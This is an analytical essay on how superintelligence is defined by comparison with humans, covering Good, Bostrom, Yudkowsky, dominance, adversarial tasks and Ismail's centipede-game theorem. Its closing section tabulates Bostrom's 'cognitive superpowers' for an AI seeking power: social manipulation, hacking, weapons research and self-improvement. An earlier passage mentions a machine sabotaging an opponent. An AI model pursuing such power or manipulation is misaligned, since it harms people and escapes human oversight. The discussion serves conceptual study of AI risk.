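# Defining superintelligence by comparison: must it win every task, or only most?

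## How superintelligence is defined by comparison

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually a machine, that far exceeds humans at thinking. The word is comparative, like "taller", so a system is superintelligent only relative to some other intellect. Such comparisons can be easy to win. A car's cruise control holds a set speed better than most drivers do, but it does nothing else, which leaves open whether it is "super" at anything.

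Most people will want to answer no, or "only in a silly sense", but it takes some work to find which part of the definition excludes the cruise controller. The definition has started to matter outside philosophy. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and a number of AI researchers and Nobel laureates have called for a ban on building superintelligence. Companies trying to build it and lawmakers trying to ban it both need some view of which systems would count.

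### Four blanks

To make "better than humans" a claim that can be checked, a writer has to specify four things. The first is the reference intellect, meaning the person, group or system that the candidate has to beat, such as an average adult, the best living specialist or a whole research institute. The second is the task set, the collection of tasks on which they are compared. The third is what counts as winning a single task, and by how wide a margin. The fourth is how many of the tasks the candidate must win. The cruise controller, for example, might have to beat most drivers at its only task, holding a speed, where winning means drifting less from the set speed.

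It is easy to overlook that winning at a task can mean different things. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of a better baker, who may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. These advantages don't always go together. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would presumably find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one.

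Bostrom has separate names for some of these ways of being better, and AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* collects them. A speed superintelligence can do all that a human intellect can do, "but much faster". A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together do far better, over a wide range of general domains, than "any current cognitive system". (That last phrase changes the reference intellect as well. A current cognitive system needn't be a single person.)

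Bostrom thinks it doesn't matter very much in the long run which of these kinds a writer has in mind, since a superintelligence of any one kind could in time develop the technology to make the others. Wilks (2019), in a Gresham College lecture, found this conclusion odd. Processors have become enormously faster, Wilks said, but AI got better because of better theories and algorithms, along with greater capacity, and not because of speed by itself. This seems right about processors, but it's less clear that it applies to a whole mind running fast, which is the case Bostrom has in mind, because such a mind would have extra hours to spend on finding better algorithms. Even if Bostrom is right, anyone who applies a definition has to classify the system as it is today, not as what it could become.

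### The wordings of Good and Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) used the term "ultraintelligent machine", rather than "superintelligence", for a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good drafted the text in April 1963, based on talks from October 1962 and January 1963, and amended it slightly in May 1964. Some later citations give the publication year as 1966.

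This definition is very demanding. It compares the machine with "any man however clever", which in effect means the cleverest person available for each activity. The comparison covers intellectual activities in general, and the machine must win at all of them by a wide margin. A machine that beat every poet at poetry but lost to one mathematician at mathematics would not qualify.

The word "all" in Good's definition supports his argument for an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people. It could then design even better machines, which would lead to the explosion. This argument only requires the machine to surpass people at designing machines, and "all" ensures that this task is included.

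Good also did not think that winning alone showed who was better at an activity. In ordinary chess, he expected a machine to sometimes beat an international grandmaster merely by using an opening trap stored in its memory, which he called "a hollow victory". His remedy was to shuffle the pieces on the back rank before each game, keeping the two bishops on squares of opposite colours. This gives 1,440 essentially distinct starting positions, too many for a machine to get by on memorised openings, but leaves the general principles of the game unchanged.

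Three decades later, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills, scientific creativity and general wisdom among these fields. The paper is cited under both 1997 and 1998 because it carries a 1997 copyright but appeared in a journal in 1998. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, an online post from August of that year, replaced "much smarter than" with "greatly outperforms" and changed almost nothing else.

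The word "practically" is the main departure from Good, because it lets a superintelligence be worse than people at something and still count as one. Bostrom kept revising the definition, not always in the same direction. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) raised the margin to "vastly outperforms" and kept "practically every field". *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short answer to the annual question of the website Edge, dropped "practically" and required superiority "in every significant cognitive domain". The 2014 book with the same main title defines a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest" (p. 22, as cited by AI Impacts).

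A chapter later, the 2014 book gives a second, looser wording, which Wilks quotes: a superintelligence need only "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in "many very general cognitive domains". This version replaces "virtually all" with "many". It relies instead on the words "very general", because machines already beat people in plenty of narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess.

| Wording | Reference intellect | Task set | What counts as a win | How many wins |
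|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | any man, however clever | intellectual activities | far surpassing | all |
| Bostrom, 1998 | the best human brains | fields, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills | being much smarter | practically every one |
| Bostrom, 2003 | the best human brains | the same fields | vastly outperforming | practically every one |
| Bostrom, 2009 | the best human brains | significant cognitive domains | vastly outperforming | every one |
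| Bostrom's book, 2014, page 22 | humans | domains of interest | greatly exceeding | virtually all |
| Bostrom's book, 2014, next chapter | the best current human minds | very general cognitive domains | greatly outperforming | many |

The definitions in this table allow for a defeat in two ways, which appear in different columns. Suppose a machine is brilliant at everything except telling by smell whether milk has gone off. It can still be a superintelligence under the 1998 wording, because losing in one field out of a great many is compatible with "practically every". It can also be one under the 2009 wording, because smelling milk is hardly a significant cognitive domain, so losing at it doesn't count.

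The two routes lead to different results when the machine loses at an important task. If that task is military strategy, say, rather than milk, the 2009 wording excludes the machine and the 1998 wording arguably doesn't. The 2014 phrase "virtually all domains of interest" allows both kinds of exception, and it doesn't specify whose interest Bostrom means. The 2014 sentence also drops the list of fields, so it doesn't single out social skills, for example, as something a superintelligence has to be good at.

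Bostrom's 1998 definition doesn't restrict what a superintelligence is made of. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured cortical tissue, and it need not be conscious. Good wondered in passing whether some whales are ultraintelligent, given an estimate that the whale brain has about three times as many neurons as the human one. But Bostrom requires a superintelligence to be an intellect, and in 2003 he excluded corporations and the scientific community partly because they are not integrated enough to be one.

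Small changes in wording can turn a demanding definition into a mild one. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024), a paper on what anyone could prove about a machine's behaviour, adapts Good's sentence to define a merely *intelligent* machine, which need only be "on a par" with any human in "many, if not all" intellectual activities. This definition keeps Good's reference intellect and task set. But Good required the machine to be far above every human, whereas here a tie in many activities is enough, so a machine could qualify while being well below some humans in others.

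### Losing at some tasks and losing some of the time

"Must a superintelligence never lose?" conflates two largely unrelated questions. One is about task share, the fraction of tasks in the set on which the candidate outperforms the reference intellect. The other is about win rate, the fraction of repeated contests at one task that the candidate wins.

Bostrom's remarks on the scientific community illustrate imperfect task share. The community can do many things that no individual can, but he noted that nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. Any ordinary person would beat it at that task every time. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had an imperfect win rate at a single task. In its 1997 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, it won two games, lost one and drew three, which was enough to win the match. Bostrom did not consider Deep Blue a superintelligence because it was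 smart only at chess and, even there, was not vastly better than the best humans.

A little arithmetic shows how far the two measures can diverge. Take a set of 100 tasks, ignore draws, and write *p*ᵢ for the candidate's win rate at task *i*. Count the candidate as better at a task when *p*ᵢ is above some cutoff *c*. Then

task share = (number of tasks with *p*ᵢ > *c*) / 100.

Two systems with the same overall record can have different task shares, depending on the cutoff for winning a task. System A wins every contest at 97 of 100 tasks and loses every contest at the other three, while system B wins 97% of contests at each task. If all the tasks come up equally often, both win 97% of contests overall. With the cutoff at one half, A has a task share of 97% and B has a task share of 100%. With the cutoff at 0.99, A's share is still 97%, but B's is zero.

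A and B would also differ as opponents. Someone who knows A's three weak tasks and can choose the task will beat A whenever they like. B has no such weak tasks, so a human challenger can only keep playing and hope to win by luck.

The claim that a superintelligence "never loses" could mean that it is certain to win at every task (*p*ᵢ = 1), or only that it is at least as likely to win as to lose at every task (*p*ᵢ ≥ ½). If a grandmaster wins one game in fifty against a chess engine, the stronger claim is false of that engine, but the weaker one can still be true.

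Some existing terms specify how often a machine must win. Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, set out a scale of machine performance within a single domain in a reference entry last revised in June 2016. A "strongly superhuman" machine is better than all humans by a significant margin. A "weakly superhuman" one is "better than all the humans most of the time", and better than most humans all of the time, so it can still lose some games to the best players. Because the scale applies to one domain at a time, a machine's grade in chess doesn't indicate what share of tasks it would win in other domains.

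Disagreements over the word "superintelligence" mostly involve three standards. The never-lose standard requires a superintelligence to match or beat the reference intellect at every task. Yudkowsky's definition fits this standard because it requires a system to be strongly superhuman, or at least optimal (so good that no better performance is possible), across all cognitive domains. The win-most standard requires a superintelligence to be better at most or nearly all tasks but allows it to be worse at some, which is the natural reading of Bostrom's "practically every" and "virtually all". The single-domain standard allows a system to be superintelligent in one domain regardless of how it performs in others. Bostrom thought this usage worth exploring in 2003 but kept it in quotation marks.

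## The view that a superintelligence must never be beaten

The best argument for the never-lose standard is about prediction. If a machine is at least as good as people at every cognitive task, it won't make any mistake that they could have seen coming, so they can rule out many things it might do without understanding how it works. A single exception makes this reasoning unsafe, even though a machine that beat every human at everything except telling whether milk has gone off would surely be impressive enough for most purposes.

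Yudkowsky's definition, which requires strongly superhuman or at least optimal performance in every cognitive domain, is a careful version of the standard. Less careful versions are still in use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, describes artificial superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. Read literally, this is impossible, because humans can already play some games, such as tic-tac-toe, perfectly.

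### Why ties have to be allowed

Yudkowsky wrote the definition for Arbital, a website of reference articles on AI alignment. A companion entry, *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, ranks levels of machine ability relative to humans and illustrates most of them with chess.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | can do nothing that its human operators can't | chess in 1966, against a master |
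| Infrahuman | clearly weaker, but makes some surprising moves | chess in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | wins some and loses some | chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | plays as well as exceptionally good humans | chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | always wins | chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | gains nothing from human advice | chess in about 2016 |
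| Strongly superhuman | is far above humans, or wins in ways that shock experts | Go in 2017, which showed the first signs |
| Optimal | plays perfectly | checkers in 2007 |

The dates are rough. The one for "efficient" rests on an impression that teams of a human and a chess program had started losing to programs playing alone, and the entry includes a request for a citation. On this ladder, Deep Blue was not superhuman in 1997, because Kasparov won a game against it. Researchers often use the word more loosely. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls its agent "superhuman" after it won 82.5% of 1,147 games.

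Requiring a superintelligence to always win works well enough for chess but fails for tic-tac-toe, where anyone who has practised a little can force a draw, even against a perfect machine. The requirement would therefore disqualify every possible machine, which is why Yudkowsky's definition accepts optimal play as an alternative to superhuman play. Two perfect players also always draw at checkers.

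Some tasks are ties because neither people nor a superintelligence can do them. Fox argues that no physical machine, however intelligent, can compute a function that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) cannot. People with pen and paper can't compute such functions either, so a superintelligence doesn't lose to them on those tasks.

Whether a task has a performance ceiling depends on what counts as part of the task. If tic-tac-toe includes only moves on the grid, the most a superintelligence can force is a draw. But in a game played in the physical world, a machine trying hard to win might find a way to sabotage the other player. Yudkowsky treats this as a richer game, with plenty of room for superhuman performance.

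### What follows if no human can see a better move

The prediction argument relies on the "efficient" step of the ladder. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* splits efficiency into a property of beliefs and a property of actions, both relative to some person or group.

A machine is epistemically efficient relative to a person if that person can't predict the direction of its errors. It can still be wrong. A superintelligence presumably wouldn't know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in a star. But a human shouldn't expect it to guess 10% too high, because the machine could follow whatever reasoning led the human to expect this and correct its guess.

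The comparison is with the stock market. Prices are often wrong, sometimes badly, but a person who claims to reliably predict 10% moves in large companies' shares a month ahead is almost certainly mistaken, though an insider with secret information might manage it. So the same market can be efficient relative to an amateur investor with a tip but inefficient relative to the insider.

Instrumental efficiency is the same idea applied to plans. Write *U* for a number that measures how well an outcome satisfies the machine's goals, and E for the expected value. A machine that follows plan π₀ is instrumentally efficient relative to a person if

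E[*U* | π₀] ≥ E[*U* | π₁]

for every alternative plan π₁ that the person can think of.

Arbital applies this to a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose someone argues that the AI would follow plan X, and a listener thinks of plan Y, which seems to produce more paperclips. If the AI is efficient relative to the listener, it won't follow X unless Y has a flaw that the listener missed or X is better than it looks. The AI may not follow Y either, because there may be an even better plan that no human has thought of. The argument therefore can't predict which plan the AI will choose, but it rules out many possibilities, including the film plot in which a brilliant machine loses because it can't understand self-sacrifice.

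The two Arbital entries differ slightly on chess. The ladder dates efficient programs to about 2016, whereas the entry on efficiency describes programs as far better than any human but not yet efficient. Both could be right if they use different tests. A program can be so good that a human who keeps overruling it does worse on average, yet still make occasional mistakes that an expert correctly recognises. The prediction argument holds only if programs meet the stricter test, that no expert ever correctly identifies a mistake.

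A simple cruise controller fails the stricter condition even at its only task, because it reacts to a hill only after the car has begun to slow down. A driver who sees the hill coming can predict the controller's error and its direction, even though the driver is worse at holding a speed over a whole journey.

### What one weak spot does to the argument

Even a few weak spots can make a machine noticeably less predictable than one with none, because people apply the argument when they think they have seen a mistake. A mistake is more likely in those cases than in a randomly chosen decision.

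Suppose a system makes a real mistake in one decision out of 1,000, and human experts notice half of these mistakes. Suppose the experts also raise a false alarm in one out of every 1,000 decisions that the system gets right. Over a million decisions they will raise 500 correct objections and 999 mistaken ones. When an expert objects, then, the expert is right a third of the time, although the system is right 99.9% of the time. "It wouldn't do that, because I can see something better" would be a poor argument about such a system. (With ten times as many false alarms it would fail only about 5% of the time, so a lot depends on how good the experts are at recognising their own mistakes.)

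An opponent can make this worse by steering the system towards a known weak spot, as researchers have done with Go programs that were otherwise far stronger than any human. Arbital allows for a machine with strange weak spots to be strongly superhuman in a domain without being efficient in it.

A commenter on Arbital's efficiency entry offered a short proof that a superintelligence would remove its own weak spots. Suppose a human can predict some error in the machine's estimates. Predicting such errors is itself a task, and a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at it, so it can predict the error too. But it would then have corrected the error, which contradicts the supposition.

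This argument assumes part of what it sets out to prove. A machine could be excellent at nearly everything but bad at finding its own errors, in which case its other weak spots would remain. Still, the proof reduces what we must assume, from the machine having no weak spots anywhere to its having none in detecting and correcting them.

Another commenter doubted that efficiency matters much, arguing that very little changes at the moment a machine becomes smarter than people in every way. In the commenter's view, neither the machine's economic value nor its danger jumps then, so efficiency is sufficient for many interesting consequences but necessary for almost none. Someone replied in the same discussion that efficiency is a plausible result of enough raw cognitive power, and a quick answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will do something visibly stupid, but conceded that people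 often assume efficiency when a weaker property would do. The objection seems right about danger, since a machine can do a great deal of harm without being efficient, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that efficiency makes a certain kind of prediction safe.

### Dominance

Economists and decision theorists have a standard way of writing "never worse, and sometimes better". Let *s*ᵢ(A) be how well A performs at task *i*. Then A dominates B if

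*s*ᵢ(A) ≥ *s*ᵢ(B) for every task *i* in the task set, and *s*ᵢ(A) > *s*ᵢ(B) for at least one.

Under the never-lose standard, a superintelligence has to dominate the reference intellect, meaning that it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The second requirement excludes a machine that only ties with humans at everything. Yudkowsky's definition is stricter, because it accepts a narrow win only where no better performance is possible.

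Dominance has the advantage of being transitive. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A is at least as good as C at every task. A is also strictly better than B at some task, so it is strictly better than C at that task too. A machine that dominates an existing superintelligence is therefore a superintelligence itself, and nobody has to test it against humans.

This only works if each performance has a score that doesn't depend on the opponent. Head-to-head results can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

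The drawback is that dominance leaves many pairs unranked. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a person who composes better music than their sister but writes worse novels. Neither dominates the other. The problem grows quickly with the number of tasks. If two people are equally likely to be better at each of *n* tasks, independently and with no ties, the chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (½)ⁿ. For ten tasks this is one in 512. Real abilities tend to be correlated, so the true chance would be higher, but a pair still goes unranked whenever each person is better than the other at some task.

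The same page replies that it would be silly to call the two siblings equals if one were better at a single skill and the other at two thousand. Most people will agree, but dominance leaves the siblings unranked rather than equal, and a defender of the never-lose standard can accept this gap. Someone deciding whether it is safe to reason about a machine in Yudkowsky's way needs to know whether it has weak spots, and two thousand victories elsewhere don't show that.

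### Tasks built to defeat one machine

If the task set includes every task that a computer could generate, no machine can meet the never-lose standard. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a simple example in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). The task is to predict each digit in a sequence of zeros and ones from the digits before it. For any program that makes such predictions, a computer can generate a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts, so the program is wrong every time.

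A program might first guess 0 and then always guess that the last digit will repeat. The sequence built to defeat it is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which a child could predict. The sequences that defeat more sophisticated programs are more complicated, but never much more complicated than the programs themselves, because each is made by running the program and flipping its answers.

Randomising the program's guesses doesn't help much. Legg points out that the builder of the sequence can simulate the program, estimate how likely it is to guess each digit, and write down the less likely one, so the program does no better than a coin toss.

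But a system that fails at a task is beaten only if someone else does better. For every computable sequence, some program predicts it perfectly, such as the one that generates it, but a human can't necessarily do what that program does. The nemesis sequence for a very large AI system might look like noise to everyone. To win, a human would need a copy of the system, a computer to run it on, and knowledge of how the sequence arose.

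Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal when the comparison covers all computable environments. An environment is anything that takes in an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A policy is a complete rule for how to act after any history, and it is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. The result applies to the policy of doing nothing and to the habits of any human, so no machine dominates any human on this task set.

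The proof uses "buddy environments". If a machine behaves differently from a person in at least one situation, one can build an environment that leads both of them to that situation and then rewards only the person's action. The person does better there, even if that action is foolish.

Marcus Hutter had earlier proposed AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to the simpler ones. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but noted that a policy tailored to one environment can beat AIXI in that environment, while probably doing worse in others. Since every policy is Pareto optimal, AIXI's Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish it from a policy of doing nothing.

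These tests may be too harsh, because they give the machine no chance to learn what a strange environment rewards. A gentler requirement, called asymptotic optimality, is that the machine should eventually do about as well as anyone could from its current position, with no penalty for early mistakes. The weak version requires only that the shortfall vanish on average over time. Lattimore and Hutter proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that no deterministic computable policy achieves even the weak version in all deterministic computable environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) adds that no computable policy achieves the strong version in all computable environments, even with randomisation. Requiring good results from the start is even less realistic, because some environments contain traps, where one wrong move does permanent damage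 without warning.

### Ismail's theorem

Nemesis sequences are artificial, and few people will mind if a superintelligence loses at them. Mehmet Ismail, an economist at King's College London, found a difficulty in a more ordinary setting, where two parties can gain by cooperating. He first posted the result in September 2022 as a preprint, *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, and published a journal version under the same title in 2024.

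Chess, Go and poker are zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Most economic and social life consists of general-sum games, such as negotiations, in which both sides can do well or badly together. Ismail argues that an AI isn't "general" unless it is superhuman at both kinds.

The theorem concerns four assumptions about a human playing against a machine: the machine is superhuman, the human has access to the machine's strategy, the human is rational and so picks the best response to it, and the machine can't predict what the human will do. Ismail first called the last assumption freedom of the mind and later strategic unpredictability. Any three of these assumptions can hold together, but not all four. According to King's College London's summary of the study (2024), if the three assumptions about the human are true, a superhuman general AI cannot exist.

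The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns either stopping the game or passing. In a common version, described in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (2022), whoever stops takes 80% of a pot of money and leaves 20% to the other player, and every pass doubles the pot. With a starting pot of $5 and four moves, the payoffs are as follows.

| How the game ends | First player | Second player |
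|---|---|---|
| First player stops at move 1 | $4 | $1 |
| Second player stops at move 2 | $2 | $8 |
| First player stops at move 3 | $16 | $4 |
| Second player stops at move 4 | $8 | $32 |
| Nobody stops | $64 | $16 |

Game theorists solve this game from the end. At move 4 the second player prefers $32 to $16 and stops. The first player foresees this and stops at move 3, since $16 is better than $8. The second player therefore stops at move 2, and the first player at move 1. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) notes that stopping at once is the only equilibrium outcome in games of this type, although both players would earn more if they passed a few times.

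Suppose the machine now fixes a plan, and the human sees it and chooses the response that earns the human the most. The machine has three possible plans in each seat.

| Machine's seat and plan | Human's best response | Machine gets | Human gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, stops at move 1 | has no move to make | $4 | $1 |
| First, stops at move 3 | stops at move 2 | $2 | $8 |
| First, never stops | stops at move 4 | $8 | $32 |
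| Second, stops at move 2 | stops at move 1 | $1 | $4 |
| Second, stops at move 4 | stops at move 3 | $4 | $16 |
| Second, never stops | never stops | $16 | $64 |

In every row except the top one, the human ends up with four times as much as the machine. The unpredictability assumption matters because a machine that knew the human's intentions could stop one move earlier.

The top row shows how the machine can avoid losing. If it always stops at the first opportunity and the players swap seats after one game, each collects $5 in total. The never-lose standard permits this tie, so the proof needs a further step to reach a contradiction. It would not need one if "superhuman" meant strictly outscoring the human, because the always-stopping machine would then fail.

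Ismail's definition adds the condition that the machine's play must not be below average. People rarely stop immediately in centipede games with a growing pot. Ismail (2019), in *One for all, all for one*, cites experiments in which they cooperate most in these games and least in games where the total is fixed. Two people who kept passing until move 3 and then swapped seats would each earn $20, so a machine that earns $5 is plausibly below average. For someone who holds the never-lose standard, this part of the proof depends entirely on the added condition, because the machine isn't beaten by its opponent but does worse than ordinary people do with each other.

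This is a reasonable thing to demand of a superintelligence, but it can conflict with never losing. Against the same well-informed human, a machine that never stopped would earn $24 over the two seats while the human earned $96. The machine would lose heavily but still earn almost five times as much as the machine that tied.

"Access" also has to mean knowing which moves the machine will make, not just the odds. Suppose the machine, playing second, stops at move 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise waits until move 4. A human who stops at once gets $4, but one who passes and plans to stop at move 3 expects 0.8 × $2 + 0.2 × $16 = $4.80. So a human who wants the most money will pass, and the machine's expected winnings are then 0.8 × $8 + 0.2 × $4 = $7.20. That is more than the human's, even though the human knew the odds and responded correctly. A human who cared more about beating the machine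 than about money could still stop at once and win by $4 to $1.

"Beaten" has no settled meaning in such games. Ismail (2022), in *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance*, suggests a benchmark that doesn't depend on who outscores whom: whether a player is sure to get at least as much as in equilibrium, even if the other player switches to something more profitable. In one example, two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma 100 times, earning 3 points each per round if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both defect. In equilibrium they always defect and finish with 100 points each. If they instead start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move, they each have 297 points going into the final round. If one of them defects in that round, the final score is 302 to 297, and the loser still has nearly three times the equilibrium score.

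This difficulty does not arise in games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) shows that in a centipede game of this kind, the strategy found by reasoning back from the end guarantees its payoff whatever the opponent does. A machine can therefore publish its strategy in such a game without lowering the payoff it is guaranteed.

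### Restricting the tasks, or what the opponent knows

A defender of the never-lose standard can restrict the task set to tasks that humans care about, leaving out artificial ones. This excludes the buddy environments, which reward arbitrary behaviour. Legg shows that a restriction can help even in theory. For any limit on the complexity of sequences, some program eventually learns to predict every sequence within it, though the program must be roughly as complex as the limit and may make many mistakes first. Similarly, the idealised agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* is not computable when it must handle every computable environment, but it would be for a finite list of them.

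Tasks that people build on purpose are harder to exclude. A spammer who can test messages against a spam filter will look for the ones it lets through. This is an everyday version of Legg's construction, and people care about spam. Restricting the task set doesn't answer Ismail either, because bargaining and cooperation are among the tasks closest to human interests.

The other option is to deny the opponent access to the machine's strategy, for instance by keeping its source code secret, so that Ismail's theorem no longer applies. Ismail's preprint recommends the opposite policy, in which governments give selected researchers access to work on superhuman machines and control the machines' access to certain human data, so that people stay unpredictable.

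Keeping the code secret protects a strategy less than it might seem to, because an opponent who plays often enough can learn a good deal about the strategy without seeing the code. A contest is also lopsided when one side reads the other's plans and keeps its own hidden. Many strong card players would lose to a beginner who could see their hand, but that wouldn't make the beginner better at cards. A fairer version of the standard would give both sides the same information. It would also count only counter-strategies that a human could work out, since seeing a superintelligence's code does little to help someone who can't predict what the code will do.

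With these restrictions, the never-lose standard is no longer impossible to meet, but it now depends on a list of permitted tasks and a rule about who may know what. Hutter's discussion of AIXI offers another way to relax the standard. He suggests that a large improvement in many environments may be desirable even if it causes a small loss in a few others.

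## The view that winning nearly everything is enough

In an endnote to his 2014 book, Bostrom explains why he allows exceptions. He writes that a very fast system that could do everything people do except dance a mazurka should still count as a speed superintelligence, because the abilities of interest are the core cognitive ones with "economic or strategic significance". The never-lose standard would disqualify this system if applied to everything people do, while Bostrom's phrases "practically every" and "virtually all" allow a vastly superior system to lose at something trivial.

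The gap between people and other animals suggests that this tolerance is reasonable. Almost everyone agrees that humans are far more intelligent than bats, but bats interpret sonar signals better than humans do, as the same book points out. If one intellect had to match another at everything before it counted as far superior, humans would not be far superior to bats. Other animals give us our only real examples of a very large gap in intelligence, so a standard that misclassifies them is probably too strict. (It's tempting to say that bats win through a special sense and not through thinking. But making sense of echoes takes a lot of processing, and people also rely on specialised brain circuits for things like language and music.)

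People already do some tasks almost perfectly, such as counting to twenty, so nothing can do them "greatly" better. Yudkowsky's definition accepts optimal performance instead, but Bostrom's doesn't, so under his definition these tasks must also be among the exceptions that "virtually" allows, or else fall outside the "domains of interest". If they were numerous and counted as domains of interest, a machine that did everything perfectly could fail to be a superintelligence.

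The qualifier in Bostrom's definition is easy to drop. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a commentary on his book, restates his win-most standard as outperforming humans in every capability. That is stricter than even the never-lose standard, which allows ties.

### An argument on LessWrong in 2011

In January 2011, commenters on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, tried to define "superhuman". XiXi's post *Link* had pointed them to World of Weird Things' *why training a.i. isn’t like training your pets* (2011), a sceptical blog post about the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then known. The blogger, Fish, joined the discussion and asked what would make an AI superhuman. People kept answering that it would be faster, or would make correct decisions faster, and Fish objected that computers already did this on many specific tasks.

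One commenter replied that such a machine "does everything intellectual that a human can do, only faster and better", crediting the explanation to another user, JoshuaZ. The commenter's examples were playing chess, writing poetry, learning Chinese, designing computers and proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Taken literally, this definition is as broad as Good's, and it doesn't allow ties.

Fish then asked whether the first AI to cover the whole range of human abilities would be superhuman by default, since machines already did most things better than people, except creativity and pattern recognition. One reply was yes, as long as the AI did everything roughly as well as a human and some things much better. Another reply quoted Bostrom's 1998 definition as the more conventional one, and added that to be "super", a system has to be "much better at most of the things" it is supposed to be super at.

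These two replies define superintelligence differently, though Fish was pleased to be getting closer to consistent, objective definitions. Suppose there are 100 tasks. A machine that ties with humans at 60 and is far better at the other 40 meets only the first definition. A machine that is far better at 99 but hopeless at one meets only the second.

The commenter who quoted Bostrom also loosened the definition, perhaps without noticing, because "most" is a much weaker word than "practically every".

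### How many tasks are "most"?

A machine that beats humans at 51 tasks out of 100 wins "most" of them, but it may lose at the other 49. Probably nobody in the 2011 thread had such a machine in mind. The survey of experts in Bostrom's book uses "most" to define a lower level of ability, *human-level* machine intelligence, which is the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

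With a threshold near one half, a machine could also count as superintelligent too early. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the first human-level general AI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. If "many" turned out to be more than half, the machine would count as superintelligent as soon as it reached human level.

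A machine that wins 99% of tasks is much more likely to beat humans at every part of a large project than one that wins 90%. Suppose a project requires 20 different tasks, drawn at random from a very large set. If the machine is better than humans at 99% of tasks, it has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of being better at all 20. At 90% the chance falls to 12%, and at 51% it is about one in 700,000. So a machine that wins 90% of tasks, which many people would call "nearly all", would usually meet at least one task in such a project that a human could do better.

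Being worse than people at one task needn't ruin a machine's whole project. The machine may be only slightly worse at the task, or it may be able to pay a person to do it. Weaknesses also tend to cluster, so a machine that is bad at 10% of tasks might be bad only at those involving, say, physical dexterity, which would never matter in most office work. It is therefore hard to judge what a machine can do from the percentage alone, without some idea of which tasks it loses.

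### Charades and persuasion

People with congenital amusia can't hum or recognise simple tunes, though in most other respects they are normal. Bostrom mentions them while discussing specialised brain circuits, then suggests that humans without the circuits for complex language might have been just another species of ape. The consequences of lacking a single ability therefore depend heavily on which ability is missing.

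If a machine loses to humans at only one task, how much that matters depends on the task. Losing at charades would matter very little, but a machine that loses at persuasion might be unable to raise money, win an election or convince anybody that its inventions work.

Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers", six tasks that would matter to an AI trying to gain power, offers a way to tell such exceptions apart. He uses a list instead of a general score because even if we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we still wouldn't know what it could do. It might just contain special-purpose algorithms for solving IQ tests.

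| Task | What it involves | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and other ways of improving minds | making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | planning and forecasting in pursuit of distant goals | overcoming intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | understanding and persuading people | recruiting human helpers |
| Hacking | finding and exploiting security flaws | taking over computers and stealing money |
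| Technology research | designing advanced technologies | building weapons or surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | doing intellectual work that earns money | buying influence and hardware |

Bostrom thinks a "full-blown superintelligence" would greatly excel at all six. But the list doesn't work as a definition of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a later set of notes from the same online reading group, an AI has one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. This means only one agent can have a given superpower at a time. If two equally capable machines existed, neither would have any of the six, even if both were far better than every human at all of them.

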